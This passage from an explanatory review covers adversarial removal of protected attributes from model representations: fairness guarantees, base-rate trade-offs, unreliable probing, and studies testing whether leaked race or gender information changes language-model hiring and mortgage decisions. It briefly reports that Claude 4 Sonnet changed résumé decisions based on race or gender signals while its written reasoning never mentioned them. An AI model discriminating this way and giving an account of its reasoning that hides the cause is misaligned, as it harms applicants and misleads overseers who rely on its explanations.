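
The diverse ensemble had the smallest gaps, and its results varied less between runs than those of the ordinary ensemble. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three did not substantially improve the results. A very large penalty made them worse, because it made the adversaries differ so much that they no longer predicted race well.

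However, a linear attacker could still recover race from the hidden layer about as well as without any adversary. This attacker is weaker than any of the adversaries, so using more diverse adversaries had not removed even the information that was easiest to find. The frozen encoder cannot fully explain this, because the two trainable layers above it could in principle have discarded race. The adversaries' learning rate was also a tenth of the main model's, which may have made it harder for them to adjust as the main model changed.

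### Guarantees against every classifier

A guarantee has to cover the best possible attacker, including those that nobody has trained. With two groups, the best attacker computes how likely a given vector is in each group and picks the group with the higher likelihood. Balunović and colleagues show that its accuracy, for equally large groups, is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest difference in selection rates that any yes-or-no rule could produce from the representation. An attacker with 56% accuracy therefore shows that Δ is at least 0.12, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on Δ.

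With an ordinary encoder, the two likelihoods can't be computed, because many inputs can lead to the same vector. Balunović and colleagues instead use normalizing flows, which are networks that can run backwards, so each vector corresponds to exactly one input. Each group gets its own flow, and training brings the two resulting distributions together. They can then compute the best attacker's answer without training an attacker. To do this, they need to know how likely each input is in each group. On real data they have to estimate these probabilities, and the guarantee then applies to the estimated distribution. The encoder also requires each person's group as an input when it is in use, and a lender or employer may not be allowed to ask for that. A guarantee against linear classifiers alone is much easier to obtain.

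In October 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed a method that keeps a trained adversary but adds a statistical test. The user chooses a limit ε for the gap in selection rates and an acceptable probability δ that the method will exceed it. The method then works as follows:

1. It sets aside part of the training data, 10% in the experiments.
2. It uses the rest to train an encoder that is likely to pass the test. During this stage an adversary gets between one and ten gradient steps for each candidate encoder.
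3. It freezes the encoder and trains an adversary on the finished representation.
4. It measures how far apart the adversary's predictions are for the two groups in the data set aside, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap.
5. If that limit is no more than ε, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and it does not try again on the same data, since repeated attempts would eventually succeed by luck.

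The guarantee limits violations of demographic parity in later decisions, not the number of bits that remain. It is still demanding because it covers every later task, including deliberate attempts to predict the attribute. For two equally large groups, a limit of 0.04 would prevent any attacker from being right more than 52% of the time.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on census and health insurance records, with gender as the attribute, and on Californian income data, with five categories of marital status. They set δ to 10% and repeated each experiment 20 times with different training data. The method stayed within the limit in at least 90% of the trials and found a solution in at least 90%. Several earlier methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, exceeded the limit much more often, especially when the later task was to predict the attribute itself. Twenty trials is a small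 number for checking a failure rate of 10%, because even with no failures the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The proof assumes independent examples from a stable population, enough data for the *t*-test that sets the confidence limit, and an optimal adversary. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their trained adversary only approximates an optimal one. Their test accounts for sampling error, but not for information the adversary misses. If an encoder had hidden gender as thoroughly as the two that Gupta and colleagues examined, an adversary without rescaling could have passed it with high confidence. Hiding an attribute by scale is probably harder here, because the encoder adds random noise to its vectors, which would mask very small differences. Gupta and colleagues found that encoders without noise were particularly prone to hidden bias. The attackers in Luo and colleagues' experiments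 were neural networks with the same architecture for every method, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of classifier.

Luo and colleagues also tried a test that replaces the adversary with an upper bound on mutual information. Gupta and colleagues had proved that if the mutual information is small enough, the gap in selection rates is limited for every later classifier. This guarantee does not depend on how well anyone trains an attacker, but it is far too strict. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, the gap was about 0.15 when the mutual information was about 0.035, yet their inequality can guarantee a gap of at most 0.15 only when the information is below 0.0025. On the census records, with a permitted gap of 0.2, this version of the test kept the actual gap close to zero and predicted income relatively poorly.

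## What goes wrong when the protected attribute is correlated with the task?

When one group has the task label more often than the other, removing the protected attribute completely also removes some of the information the model needs for its task. This happens even with a perfect adversary. A real adversary can also use task information to predict the attribute, so training may remove useful features from the encoder's output while leaving the attribute in. The main remedy is to give the adversary the true label as an input, so that the encoder has to remove only the information about the attribute that the label does not already provide.

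### The price of equal selection rates

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suitable for a post, so the groups' base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. A model that satisfies demographic parity selects both groups at the same rate, which can match at most one of these base rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between the base rates.

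The proof takes only a few lines. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the base rates and *s* the share that the model selects in both groups. Each wrong decision moves a group's selection rate away from its base rate by at most one person, so the distance between *p*ₐ and *s* cannot exceed that group's error rate, Errₐ. It follows that

$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\le\; |p_0 - s| + |s - p_1| \;\le\; \mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1$$

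If 60% of men and 30% of women are suitable, and a model shortlists the same share of each group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30%. A model that shortlists 60% of each group can be right about every man, but it must shortlist at least 30 unsuitable women for every 100 women. If it shortlists 30%, it must reject at least 30 suitable men for every 100 men. If it shortlists 45%, it makes at least 15 mistakes per 100 people in each group. At least one group therefore always has an error rate of 15% or more, and neither more data nor a better encoder can change that.

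The overall error rate can hide this problem. If men make up 90% of the applicants, a model that shortlists 60% of everyone could be wrong about only 3% of applicants, all of them women.

"Error" here means disagreement with the recorded label. If past recruiters overlooked suitable women, some of the 30 women counted as wrongly shortlisted may be suitable. The bound still holds, but part of the disagreement is then an improvement.

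Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for representations that still contain some group information. This version lowers the bound by Δ, the largest gap in selection rates that the representation allows. In the example, the error rates can sum to zero only if Δ is at least 0.3. The best attacker's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, so an attacker could then identify gender at least 65% of the time. One such attacker guesses "man" for every suitable candidate and "woman" for everyone else, and is right about 60 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women. A score of 65% would therefore not show that the adversary had failed, because any representation that allows perfect decisions lets an attacker do at least that well.

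To see the cost in practice, Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers on the Adult census records, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. They then added an adversary with one hidden layer and gradually increased its weight:

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
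| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The results fit the theory, but the bound explains little of the rise in error. At exact parity it requires a sum of at least 0.197, and the ordinary network's sum was already higher. An adversary weight of 5 closed more than four fifths of the parity gap and raised the sum by only 0.020. Increasing the weight to 50 closed the gap by only another 0.004 and raised the sum by 0.065, so most of the rise in error came from increasing the weight beyond 5.

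### Two projections with the same adversary accuracy

The base-rate bound concerns representations that no longer contain the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that adversarial training may not produce one even under very favourable conditions. In their example, the task is to predict a person's profession, and gender is the attribute to remove. The input has two features, one for profession and one for gender. The encoder projects them onto a line, giving a single number that is the only input to both the task classifier and the adversary.

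Four people are enough to show the problem. Positive numbers stand for "surgeon" in the profession feature and "man" in the gender feature. One projection uses profession alone. The other is slanted at 45 degrees, so it adds the two features and divides by √2:

| Person | Profession feature | Gender feature | Profession only | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
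| Female surgeon | 5 | −1 | 5 | 2.83 |
| Male nurse | −5 | 1 | −5 | −2.83 |

With both projections, the sign of the number correctly predicts everyone's profession. The adversary in this setup can only multiply the number by a weight, so its guess also depends only on the sign. If it guesses "man" for positive numbers, it is right about the male surgeon and the female nurse and wrong about the other two, so its accuracy is 50%. The opposite rule has the same accuracy. The adversary's accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer one projection to the other.

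Training the task classifier favours the slanted projection, which uses gender, because a max-margin classifier maximises the distance from its decision boundary, here at zero, to the closest example. That distance is 1 for the projection on profession alone and 1.41 for the slanted one. A new female surgeon whose profession feature is only 1 would score 1 on the projection on profession alone, but (1 − 1)/√2 = 0 on the slanted one, exactly on the boundary. A man with the same profession feature would score 1.41 on the slanted projection.

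A more flexible attacker could identify the gender of all four people from either projection, because all four numbers differ. The example depends on a weak adversary and on borderline cases that fit the stereotype. When gender and profession are strongly correlated, borderline cases usually do fit the stereotype, because few people break it.

### The general result and its assumptions

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends the example to any number of features. It assumes the following:

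- The features are frozen and disentangled, which means that some coordinates contain only task information and the others only information about the attribute.
- The task features alone can predict the task perfectly with a linear rule, and the attribute features can do the same for the attribute.
- A trainable linear layer combines the features into the final representation, and the task classifier and the adversary are both linear.
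- The task classifier maximises its margin.
- Among the examples closest to the clean classifier's boundary, the attribute features would also separate the task labels.

Under these assumptions, there is always a representation that depends on the protected attribute and gives the task classifier a larger margin than the clean representation does, while the adversary's accuracy is exactly the same on both.

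The proof starts from the clean projection and tilts it slightly towards the attribute, which removes very little of the task signal and adds much more of the attribute. In the example, reducing the weight on profession from 1 to 0.99 allows a weight of √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14 on gender, which raises the margin from 1 to 1.13. Examples farther from the boundary may move towards it, but if the tilt is small enough, none will cross it. Every score keeps its sign, so the adversary's accuracy stays the same.

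However, adversarial training usually uses the adversary's loss, which can differ between two representations even when the adversary's accuracy is the same. The second part of the theorem covers this case for an adversary that also maximises its margin. It further assumes that the task and attribute labels agree for the examples closest to the clean classifier's boundary, and that the attribute features are predictive enough of the task there. Under these assumptions, the tilted representation achieves a better combined objective than the clean one, so training can move an encoder away from the clean solution even if it starts there.

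These assumptions help the adversary in one respect, because the features are already disentangled. But they are far from ordinary practice, where encoders usually continue to learn and most models train with cross-entropy, which approaches the max-margin solution on separable data only as training continues indefinitely. The theorem proves that the failure can happen in a simple setting, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens in real models.

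### Tests with negation, gender, race and sentence length

To measure the effect of correlation, Kumar and colleagues built several versions of each dataset with a different predictive correlation, κ. This is the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute label agree, when both have two values:

$$\kappa = P(\text{task label} = \text{attribute label})$$

At κ = 0.5 the two labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always agree. Examples that fit the correlation form the majority group, and those that break it form the minority group. A model that relies on the attribute will tend to do badly on the minority group, where the attribute predicts the wrong label.

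Their spuriousness score ψ compares a model's accuracy on this minority group with that of a clean classifier that does not use the attribute:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{minority})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{minority})}\,\right|$$

If a clean classifier labels 90% of the minority group correctly and the tested model labels 72% correctly, the score is 0.2. A score of zero means the tested model is as accurate on that group as the clean one. The score measures how much the model uses the protected attribute, not whether it encodes it.

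Three datasets contain real text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model decides whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The unwanted feature is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which often goes with contradiction but does not prove it. The other two datasets are the Twitter collections that Elazar and Goldberg used, with gender as the attribute for the mention task and race for the sentiment task. Kumar and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset and trained the RoBERTa text encoder together with a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. They tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2.

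They also made a synthetic dataset in which the task is to detect number words such as "fifteen". They added the word "pad" ten times to sentences that contain number words, so that sentence length, the unwanted feature, is correlated with the task. With this dataset, they could change a sentence's length and see directly whether the model's prediction changed.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower spuriousness score than ordinary training at every κ, but the score stayed well above zero, and no value of λ brought it to zero. On the two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score. A modest effect could have gone undetected, however, because each test set had only about 2,000 tweets. If a test set had the same κ as the training data, only about 200 tweets would belong to the minority group at κ = 0.9.

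On synthetic data, ordinary training had a spuriousness score of zero, meaning the model ignored sentence length. Adversarial training also scored zero when the labels were clean. But when Kumar and colleagues flipped 10% or 30% of the labels at random, adversarial training made the model rely on length, while ordinary training still did not. The effect grew with κ and shrank with stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

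A related test began with a classifier trained on uncorrelated data, so that it did not use the unwanted feature. After adversarial training on correlated data, the spuriousness score rose on both the synthetic data and MultiNLI. The synthetic result is good evidence that the adversary caused the rise, because ordinary training on similar data had not caused any reliance on length. The MultiNLI result is weaker evidence, because ordinary training on correlated MultiNLI data produces even higher scores than adversarial training, so the correlation alone could explain the rise.

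To estimate the clean classifier's accuracy for the spuriousness score, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on examples that all had the same attribute value, such as only tweets by women. This classifier cannot learn to use gender, but it may do worse on men's tweets because it has never seen any. The clean accuracy would then be too low, which could hide some of the tested model's reliance on gender. In the synthetic data, the score agreed fairly well with the direct test of changing sentence length. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.95 at the two noise levels, though each comes from only a handful of values of κ.

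Null-space projection has the same problem, though it uses no adversary. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the attribute and deletes the direction that the classifier relies on. Kumar and colleagues applied it to task classifiers that did not use the attribute, so a correct method would have left their predictions unchanged. But when the labels were correlated, task accuracy eventually fell to about 50%. Even when they retrained the task classifier after each deletion, accuracy fell by more than 20% for κ above 0.8. The classifiers trained to predict the attribute had relied partly on task features, so the method deleted those too.

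### Why an accuracy of κ does not show removal

Correlation also makes an attacker's score harder to interpret. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting negation only to a level above 50% that rose with κ. This is compatible with success, because even a perfectly clean representation, which contains the task label and nothing else about negation, would give a similar result. An attacker could use the label to guess "negation" for every contradiction and "no negation" for every other pair, and would be right in a fraction κ of cases.

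Successful removal would therefore produce an accuracy of κ, but a representation that still encodes negation can produce the same accuracy. Suppose that 80% of contradictions contain a negation word (κ = 0.8), and that the representation contains a clue that splits the contradictions into two equal halves. In one half, 95% contain a negation word, and in the other, 65% do. The attacker's best guess is "negation" in both halves, so it is right for (95 + 65)/2 = 80% of the contradictions, the same as without the clue.

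The clue becomes visible if the test includes only contradictions and weights those with and without negation equally. The attacker can then guess "negation" only for the half in which negation is more common. This correctly identifies 59% of the contradictions with a negation word and 87.5% of those without one. The average is 73%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so conditional leakage is 23 points even though ordinary accuracy was exactly κ.

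It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and report a leak where there is none. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic data and MultiNLI so that their representations would not contain the unwanted feature, then tried to predict the feature from those representations. At κ = 0.5, accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. At higher values of κ, accuracy rose because the attacker could use the task features, so someone who compared it with 50% would have reported a leak.

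Elazar and Goldberg avoid this difficulty by using balanced test tweets, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues avoid it by accounting for leakage in the labels. Tests on biographies still have the problem because a person's occupation is itself a clue to gender, so some of the attacker's success comes from information the model needs for its task.

### Giving the adversary the true label

One way to avoid penalizing the encoder for keeping the task label is to give the adversary that label. This changes the target from demographic parity to equalized odds. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) expresses the corresponding goal as low mutual information between the representation and the attribute given the label, *I(Z;A|Y)*.

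When the representation *Z* determines the label *Y* exactly, the total information about the attribute *A* splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;A) = I(Y;A) + I(Z;A|Y)$$

The first part is the information in the label itself, and the second is everything else. Training against an ordinary adversary penalizes both. If the adversary is also given the label, training penalizes only the second, because finding the label in the representation doesn't improve the adversary's predictions. In the hiring example, with equal numbers of men and women, the label contains about 0.07 bits of information about gender. An adversary given only the label can reach a loss of 0.93 bits, so the encoder should aim for that loss instead of 1 bit.

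Zhang and colleagues proved that a model satisfies equalized odds if an optimal adversary, given the model's output and the label, achieves no lower loss than it would from the label alone. They also changed the training update because, when gender helps with the task, a step that improves task performance can also help the adversary. Their update removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, then adds a term that increases the adversary's loss.

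At first, the models still often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, which suggests that training was removing information about the label itself. Zhang and colleagues got better results by gradually increasing the adversary's weight and reducing the model's step size. In the final model, the remaining differences between men and women in false positive and false negative rates were not statistically significant.

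*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the representation instead of the output and used two adversaries. One is trained to distinguish the groups among people with label 1, and the other among people with label 0. If the two groups' representations match exactly within each label, equalized odds holds. The groups can still have different selection rates, so the base-rate bound no longer rules out a perfect classifier.

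Zhao and colleagues compared their method with others on the Adult census records. Their two adversaries reduced violations of equalized odds more than the single adversary of Madras and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to the second adversary and partly to a better loss function, but did not test the two changes separately.

### What equalized odds leaves in place

A model can satisfy equalized odds and still select one group much more often. Let TPR be the share of suitable people whom the model selects and FPR the share of unsuitable people whom it selects. If both are the same in the two groups, the gap in selection rates is

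$$(p_0 - p_1)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

The gap can therefore be as large as the difference in base rates, which is the limit Zhao and colleagues proved for their method. The formula also shows why equalized odds and demographic parity conflict. If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when TPR equals FPR. The model then selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, so it is useless for telling them apart.

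The counts that Zhang and colleagues published for the census data show how much inequality can remain:

| Share of the group | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a high income | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Model is wrong | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |

After debiasing, the model nearly satisfied equalized odds, but it still predicted a high income for men almost twice as often as for women. In the test data, 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women had a high income. Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on what the label means. If it records a fact accurately, the gap reflects a real difference between the groups. But if it records past decisions by biased recruiters, training with an adversary that has access to the label will preserve their bias as if it were legitimate information.

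The model was also still wrong about men more often than about women, because it made far more errors on high earners than on low earners, and more of the men were high earners. Zhao and colleagues reduce this difference by giving errors on high earners and errors on low earners equal total weight. On the census data, this brought the gap between the groups' error rates almost to zero at the highest adversary weight, compared with about 0.12 for the other methods. However, it made predictions noticeably less accurate, because only a quarter of the people in the data had high incomes and the method gave that quarter as much weight as the other three quarters combined.

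The drop in accuracy was smaller when the labels were more evenly divided. In the COMPAS data, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years, 40.0% of white and 52.9% of Black defendants had the label "reoffended". On this data, the method had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness of those Zhao and colleagues compared.

They measured only predictions and did not train new attackers on the finished representations, so their results provide little evidence about conditional leakage. The adversaries can also miss information within each label, for the same reasons an ordinary adversary can miss it overall. Kumar and colleagues expect similar failures from any method that relies on a classifier to find the attribute, but they did not test adversaries that receive the true label.

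The guarantee also depends on the choice of label. If a company trains a representation to satisfy equalized odds for suitability and later uses it to predict how long employees will stay, people equally likely to stay may receive different predictions depending on their gender.

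## Does the information that remains affect the model's decisions?

Information left in a representation affects the decisions of some models but not others, and an attacker's score is a poor way to tell which. A model can store a property that is useless for its task. It can also treat groups fairly while the information remains, then become unfair again when someone retrains its last layer. Researchers have to change the input, the representation or the final classifier and check whether the decisions change to find out if a model uses an attribute.

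### Properties that a model stores without needing them

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether an attacker's success shows that a model relies on the information the attacker finds. They trained an encoder only on MultiNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. This encoder could not learn to use tense for its task, because tense never varied. For comparison, they trained a second encoder of the same design on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then trained attackers to predict tense from each encoder's representations of other sentences.

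The attackers did about equally well on both encoders. With one type of LSTM, accuracy was 82.8% for the encoder that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% for the other, against 50% for guessing. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the word vectors started at random, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% for both encoders, which is still above chance.

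Ravichander and colleagues provide an even clearer case, using an artificial task and adversarial debiasing. The model had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings, so the *c* had no bearing on the answer. The model got every pair right, which means the *c* never changed its decision, but an attacker could still detect the *c* from the representation with 90.3% accuracy.

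They then trained the model against an adversary that tried to detect the *c*. At λ = 1, the adversary's accuracy was 49.4%, the model still got every pair right, and a new attacker detected the *c* with 94.5% accuracy. At all six values of λ they tried, the attacker did better than it had when the model was trained without an adversary. The *c* was therefore still easy to recover, and it still had no effect on the model's decisions.

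The experiment doesn't show that leaks are harmless, though, because a random letter is an easy case. Unlike the letter, race and gender often correlate with the label in real data.

### What would count as evidence of use

The simplest test is to change the attribute in the input and keep everything else the same, for instance by submitting the same CV under a man's name and then a woman's. If the decisions differ, the model must be using the name. If they don't, the name had no effect in that setting but might in another.

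*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* shows that the prompt can change how biased a model's decisions are. With simple prompts that included a warning against bias, four open models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. When the prompts also described the company, the gap in interview rates for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The models also favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges when the CV gave no other sign of race.

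Swapping names can also miss bias triggered by writing style. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), changing the gender of the name signed under a prompt had almost no effect on a language model's answer, but the answers differed in complexity and style depending on whether the prompt used language associated more with women or with men. Similarly, an adversarially debiased encoder that had lost information about names but kept information about writing style could pass a name-swap test even if style still affected the model's decisions.

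Reading a model's explanation cannot replace these tests. In the hiring experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signals of race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Researchers can also intervene on the representation. They can delete the attribute, as Kim and colleagues did with chest X-rays, and see whether performance changes. Or they can use activation patching, which takes the representation of an input that has a property and inserts it while the model processes an input without that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that deletion tests whether the information matters for the behaviour, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Deletion works as a test only if it removes the attribute and little else. This is hard when the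 attribute is correlated with the task, as Kumar and colleagues found with null-space projection.

Finally, researchers can freeze the encoder and train a new final classifier. This shows how a classifier could use the remaining information if doing so helped it fit the training data. The current classifier may behave differently.

### Deleting grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the deletion test on properties of language in *Amnesic Probing*. They used null-space projection to delete a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vector for each word, until a linear classifier could predict the property no better than by always guessing its most common value. Then they checked how often BERT could still predict the word itself.

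Deleting any directions from a model's representations can lower its accuracy, so the experiment included two controls. The first deletes the same number of directions at random. The second gives the deleted property back to the model as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

The table gives accuracy in percent. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it started at about 94%.

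| Property | Most common value | Attacker | BERT after random deletion | BERT after deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The attacker could predict the start of a phrase far better than the baseline, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT. Deleting part-of-speech information did much more harm than deleting random directions, so BERT was evidently using it. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions, and deleting that many at random was almost as destructive, which shows why the random control is needed. Across the six properties studied, the attacker's accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's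 importance, although six is a small sample.

Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the setting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use information about phrases in earlier layers, which a test on the final vectors would miss. The deletion is also only linear, as with the chest X-rays. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes more precise ways to delete a property, which would make such tests clearer.

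### Retraining the last layer

A model can become fairer because its final classifier has learned to ignore gender, even though its encoder still represents gender as before. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov looked for this in RoBERTa models that predict a person's occupation from a biography. They changed the training data instead of using an adversary. One method balanced men and women within each occupation by dropping examples, another did so by repeating examples, and a third removed first names and gendered words.

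After training, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. To measure bias, they calculated how much more often the model correctly identified women's occupations than men's, for each occupation, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the model's errors follow gender stereotypes.

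They also measured how easily gender could be extracted from the encoder, using a version of the description-length test that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used. The test produces a compression score, which is higher when gender is easier to learn from the representation.

| Training data for the encoder | Gender compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
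| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples to balance the data appeared to reduce bias by far the most, but most of the bias returned when the last layer was retrained. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, but the sum of the gaps in false positive rates also fell and rose again, from 0.08 for the original model to 0.03 after balancing and back to 0.08 after retraining. Removing names and gendered words reduced bias less at first, but the bias hardly grew when the last layer was retrained.

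In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the final layer on the balanced data. The correlation was just 0.15, although the encoder still contained all of its original gender information. A model's decisions can therefore improve a great deal without any change to its representation, but anyone who reuses the encoder also gets that gender information.

The compression score explained only about 5% of the variation in the correlation measure before retraining, but 30% afterwards. This suggests that leakage better predicts how biased a later classifier could become than how biased the present one is. However, the relationship depends on the task. When models had to work out which person a pronoun referred to, the compression score explained 82% of the variation in one bias measure even before retraining.

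The retraining data contained the original imbalance, so the new layer could fit the data better by using gender. A new layer trained on balanced data might not have used it. The study did not test adversarial debiasing, but the same risk applies wherever an attacker can still recover gender from an adversarially trained encoder.

### Does less leakage go with fairer decisions?

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared leakage with fairness directly, and included adversarial debiasing among the methods they tested. They encoded the skewed race and sentiment tweets with a frozen DeepMoji, and biographies labelled with 28 occupations with a frozen BERT. They trained further layers on top of each encoder, then trained a neural network to predict the protected attribute from the last hidden layer.

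Their fairness measure is based on equality of opportunity. For each task label, they calculated the difference between the groups in the share of examples classified correctly, then combined these differences into one average gap. The table shows some of their results, with attacker accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Tweets: attacker | Tweets: gap | Biographies: attacker | Biographies: gap |
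|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Resampling to equalise outcomes | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| Model receives the attribute | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Contrastive training | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |

Shen and colleagues developed contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of examples with the same task label while mixing the groups. It removed by far the most information, but on the biographies it left a slightly larger gap than training without debiasing did.

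On the tweets, the adversaries closed three quarters of the gap, although an attacker could still identify the group 78.8% of the time. Resampling did just as well without reducing leakage at all. A method that gives the model the protected attribute and trains it on balanced data also did just as well.

Overall, the correlation between low leakage and fair decisions was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies, so biography models with less leakage tended to be slightly less fair. Shen and colleagues calculated these correlations by fitting a statistical distribution to five training runs per method and drawing 20,000 random samples for each group of methods. The samples add no evidence beyond the original runs, and a different choice of methods could change the result. For example, including a method designed to combine full leakage with fair decisions makes a strong positive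 correlation less likely. Comparisons between individual models are better evidence. On the tweets, two models with almost the same leakage had gaps of 38.8 and 9.4 points.

These results do not contradict the theory that completely removing the attribute guarantees demographic parity, because no method removed it completely and the study measured a different kind of fairness.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and also found that internal measures of bias do not necessarily correlate with bias in applications, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy test data. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023), Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard argue that a model's stereotyped associations and its unequal performance across groups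 can vary independently.

Some studies that look inside one model at a time find a stronger link. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) used the same neutral sentences, such as "My friend is a nurse", to measure both language models' internal representations and the text they generated next. Professions and other terms that leaned towards one gender internally tended to lean the same way in the text. Bouchouchi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weaker correlations partly because they used different prompts and data for the two measurements. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) likewise found a correlation of 0.55 in the chat version of LLaMA-2, and a weaker one in BERT.

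These results can be consistent with those of Shen and colleagues, because they address different questions. A model may write about nurses as women because it associates nurses with women, but a second model with less gender information is not necessarily fairer.

Bouchouchi and colleagues also deleted the gender direction from every layer and concluded that the encoded associations contribute to gendered text. When they fine-tuned the models to reduce bias, the text became less biased but the internal associations remained. Asking for a description in the style of the 1950s brought the bias back.

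A model's output can contradict its internal representations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested such models, which process both images and text, on pictures of people whose gender was unclear. Some models internally represented a nurse or florist as closer to female, yet answered "male" when forced to choose.

### Mortgage applications that differ only in the name

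*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two researchers at the Bank of England, is the most detailed test of whether hidden information can change decisions. The researchers created 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The main model was Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with 48 layers, which had to answer "approve" or "deny".

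The model was fair by the name-swap test. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It decided differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10, as would be expected by chance.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the representations at the last token of each application, where the model produces its answer. They subtracted the vector for the white-associated name from the vector for the Black-associated name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. In the two layers where they compared it with the whole representation, it was only about 1% of the size.

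To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the representation while the model processed an application, a technique called activation steering. They tested 100 pairs of applications, in which the model had approved 32 of those with white-associated names. Steering the representations of these 32 towards those of Black-associated names in layers 18 to 24, at a strength of 40, turned almost all of the approvals into denials. The same steering in early or late layers had little effect.

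Pushing denied applications with Black-associated names towards the white-associated names produced far fewer approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a bias in one direction. But the two tests also start from different decisions. If any strong disturbance makes the model more likely to deny, that would produce some of the same asymmetry.

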